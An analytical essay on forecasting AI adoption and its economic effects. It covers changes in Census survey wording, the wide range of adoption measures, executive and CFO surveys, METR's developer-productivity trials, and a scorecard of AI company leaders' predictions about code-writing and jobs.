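Highfill and Samuels found a similar gap between what firms intended and what happened. They compared firms' reasons for adopting AI in 2016–18, reported in a 2019 Census survey, with later production data for each industry. In industries where many firms wanted to automate labour, labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount, though those industries used more capital and bought fewer services from others. The clearest link was between wanting to expand the range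 of goods and services and faster productivity growth. The data are coarse and describe AI from before ChatGPT, but they give little support for treating firms' aim of automating labour as a forecast of fewer workers.

### How a new question can look like a bad forecast

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use from "in producing goods or services" to "in any of its business functions". The measured share of firms using AI rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent under the new wording, which also counted uses such as bookkeeping and marketing, though few firms had changed how they used AI.

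The new wording can make a forecast that was too high look too low. Suppose an analyst in September 2025 had projected AI use for March 2026. Allen puts growth over the previous year at 68 percent, and half a year at that pace would take the share from 10 to 13 percent. The Bureau recorded 19 percent that March, 6 points above the forecast. But the new wording multiplied the measured share by about 1.7, which converts the 13 percent forecast to 22 percent, 3 points too high. Some of the jump between September and November was real growth, and allowing for that at the old pace lowers the converted forecast to about 20.6 percent, still too high. Correcting the model for the apparent 6-point shortfall would therefore make the next forecast worse.

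The older forecasts also can't be corrected with a single conversion factor. Allen reports that at the changeover the measured share rose by 47 percent in professional services and 159 percent in manufacturing, where much of the AI use evidently happens away from the factory floor.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used European data to predict how many US firms would report using AI if asked a broader question. The bank's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that about five times as many European firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. Applying the European pattern to the 10 percent of US firms that used AI for production gave 45 percent, but the broader question found 17 percent. The economists attribute the gap mostly to remaining differences in survey design, since the European survey names eight technologies, which may remind respondents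 of uses they had forgotten. The ratio may also not carry over from one economy to another.

The Bureau has since changed the wording again. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that an executive order led the survey to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" from 19 October 2026. The national share went from 24.6 to 24.2 and then 25.0 percent, so the new name has made no visible difference so far.

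### From 18 to 78 percent

At the end of 2025, American adoption could be anything from under a fifth to over three quarters, depending on the measure.

| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census) | 18% |
| Workers employed at those firms (Census) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% |
| Workers at firms that use language models, according to executives | 54% |
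| Workers at firms that use any AI, according to executives | 78% |

Some of the range comes from whether firms or workers are counted. Large firms use AI more, so counting workers gives a higher rate. In Allen's data, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of firms and have 27 percent of jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9 percent of firms and have 56 percent of jobs. Allen thinks such differences in who is in the sample account for a considerable share of the gap. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent, which is 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures.

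The rest of the difference must come from who answers the surveys and what they count as AI use. Allen suggests that Census respondents may think only of substantial uses, and about a tenth of them don't know whether their firm uses AI. Executives see more of the firm, but they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

Adoption can also be measured from payment records. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The figure appears to be the 55.9 percent published by Ramp, which handles business spending. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that Ramp's index covers only its own customers, and that a payment doesn't show whether anyone used the product. A forecast of 50 percent adoption for 2026 could therefore be judged right or wrong depending on which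 measure is chosen afterwards.

### Gains expected and gains reported

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia around the end of 2025 for *Firm Data on AI*. Sixty-nine percent of firms used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts the average productivity gain over that time at 0.29 percent. The same executives expect a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, almost five times as much, and 0.7 percent fewer jobs. US employees, surveyed separately, expect AI to add 0.5 percent to employment at their firms.

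This contrast can't measure the executives' accuracy, because it compares their forecast with a past they weren't asked to predict. They expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69 to 75 percent, so their forecast depends mostly on larger gains at firms that already use AI and have so far got little out of it.

Yotzov and colleagues still have a reasonable case for asking executives. AI is changing too fast for extrapolation, historical analogies may not fit, and nobody knows every part of the economy, but executives know their own part. Another survey has checked whether they can also forecast it.

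Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, most of them from a long-running panel of chief financial officers. Their appendix shows that the panel's year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, costs and wages, averaged by sector for each year from 2022 to 2025, were close to what the same firms later reported. For the economy as a whole, the panel missed the strong recovery in sales in 2021.

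That is a respectable record, but none of the four variables is about AI. CFOs have forecast sales and wages for their whole careers and can check those forecasts against quarterly accounts, which don't show AI's contribution separately. The averages also hide the errors of individual firms, which can cancel out within a sector.

When asked directly, the same executives said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025, but the effects on revenue and headcount that they attributed to AI imply a gain of only 0.6 percent. Baslandze and colleagues think the additional revenue will probably come later. Another possibility is that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

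The panel also made an adoption forecast that can soon be checked. About 59 percent of the firms had invested in AI in 2025, and 85 percent expected to in 2026. Even these two figures use different definitions, since the 2025 figure counts firms that answered yes to a question about investing, and the 2026 figure counts firms that named an amount above zero.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

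The best evidence that people overestimate AI's help comes from a trial by the non-profit METR. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterward, knowing how much AI they had used, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The tasks with AI took 19 percent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

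The result applies to the tools of early 2025, not to today's coding agents. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the true gain is larger, because by then many developers would not work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part.

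The blogger TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found that AI sped up work by 6 percent across all tasks and by 12 percent on tasks where developers had predicted it would save a lot of time. So developers seem to have some idea of where AI will help.

Executives' survey estimates of what AI has already done are opinions, because nobody observed what would have happened without AI. This matters for anyone who uses them in a productivity forecast, where they look like measurements.

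### What AI company leaders said

Heads of AI companies have made bolder forecasts, with dates.

| Forecast | Due | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents came into use; little change in output |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
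| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Roughly met inside Anthropic; unmeasured elsewhere |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025: AI does perhaps half the development of one project | April 2026 | No published count |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | 2026 to 2030 | Nowhere near at the early date; otherwise pending |
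| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), February 2026: AI fully automates white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | February to August 2027 | Pending; since softened |

Amodei did not specify whose code his 90 percent forecast covered. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* applied it to the whole industry and found it far from true. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* read it more generously, as a forecast about Anthropic alone, and still concluded about seven months after the forecast that it had probably not come true.

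The 12-month forecast did better. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, who put the AI-generated share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". No such figure exists for the world's code. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code had written about 4 percent of commits (saved changes) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. The total for all AI tools was higher by an unknown amount. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), written just over a year after Amodei's remark by a blogger who had expected to laugh at it, says that AI may well have been writing 90 percent of new lines.

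Amodei's forecast of AI's capability was at worst a few months too early, but people misread what it meant. Within days, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, presented it as a warning about software developers' jobs, but developers' share of the US labour force has held up. Writing code is only one of a developer's tasks, and the number of lines is a poor measure even of that, because a machine can easily write more lines than the work requires.

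Altman's 2025 forecast was right about when the technology would arrive, since coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among developers that year. But the effect on companies' output was small, judging by the CFOs' 0.6 percent figure. Altman said only that the changes "may" happen, so even a complete failure wouldn't have refuted the forecast.

*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos 2026) reports that Altman said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and that his "intuitions were just off". Models falling short of OpenAI's expectations can't explain the error, since models had beaten most forecasts. Either firms adopted them too slowly or using them didn't remove the jobs. The Census answers favour the explanation that use didn't remove jobs, but slow adoption must have contributed too, since only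 a fifth of firms were using AI.

Suleyman has instead retreated to a much weaker claim than full automation of white-collar tasks. He said in June that he expected AI to help workers complete those tasks, not to replace their roles. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs runs until 2030. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has fallen by far less than half, and economists disagree about whether AI caused the fall.

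### Why six months is easier than ten years

Firms' six-month forecasts are fairly accurate partly because little can change in that time. A firm knows its budget, its software contracts and which trials are under way. At the end of 2025, 22 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. About four fifths of those firms must already have been using it, unless many users were planning to stop.

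In the five forecasts above, firms missed by about 1 point on average, while a rule that adoption would stay where it was would have missed by about 2.5. Firms also beat a rule that repeated the previous half-year's growth in February 2024 and April 2026, the two dates for which the published figures allow the comparison. Firms did better against these simple rules than BLS did against the rule that occupational shares would stay unchanged.

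This skill does not carry over to ten-year forecasts, which depend on the pace of growth. Firms have predicted that pace much less reliably than the level of adoption. In early 2024 they expected four times as much growth in adoption over the next six months as occurred, and in spring 2026 they expected at most two thirds of the growth that followed.

The pace of adoption is unstable. The share of firms using AI rose at a rate of about 4.8 points a year between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, then at about 12 points a year until early October. Starting from today's 25 percent, the slower rate gives 73 percent in 2036, while the faster one gives every firm in America by early 2033. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, but an analyst fitting a curve would still have to choose between the two halves of a single year. In September 2025 an investment firm's chart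 seemed to show AI use at large companies starting to fall. Under the broader survey question, about 30 percent of those companies were using AI by February 2026 and 41 percent by October.

Long forecasts also have to account for changes in AI capability, which six-month forecasts can nearly ignore. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose 16-fold in about 13 months, while the share of firms using AI rose by less than half in a year. The Census series is a reasonable base for a ten-year forecast of use if firms keep adopting AI at a pace that doesn't depend on what the models can do. But if adoption jumps once agents can take over whole projects, the series so far contains almost no information about when that will happen, and asking firms about the next six months will reveal the jump only shortly before it comes.
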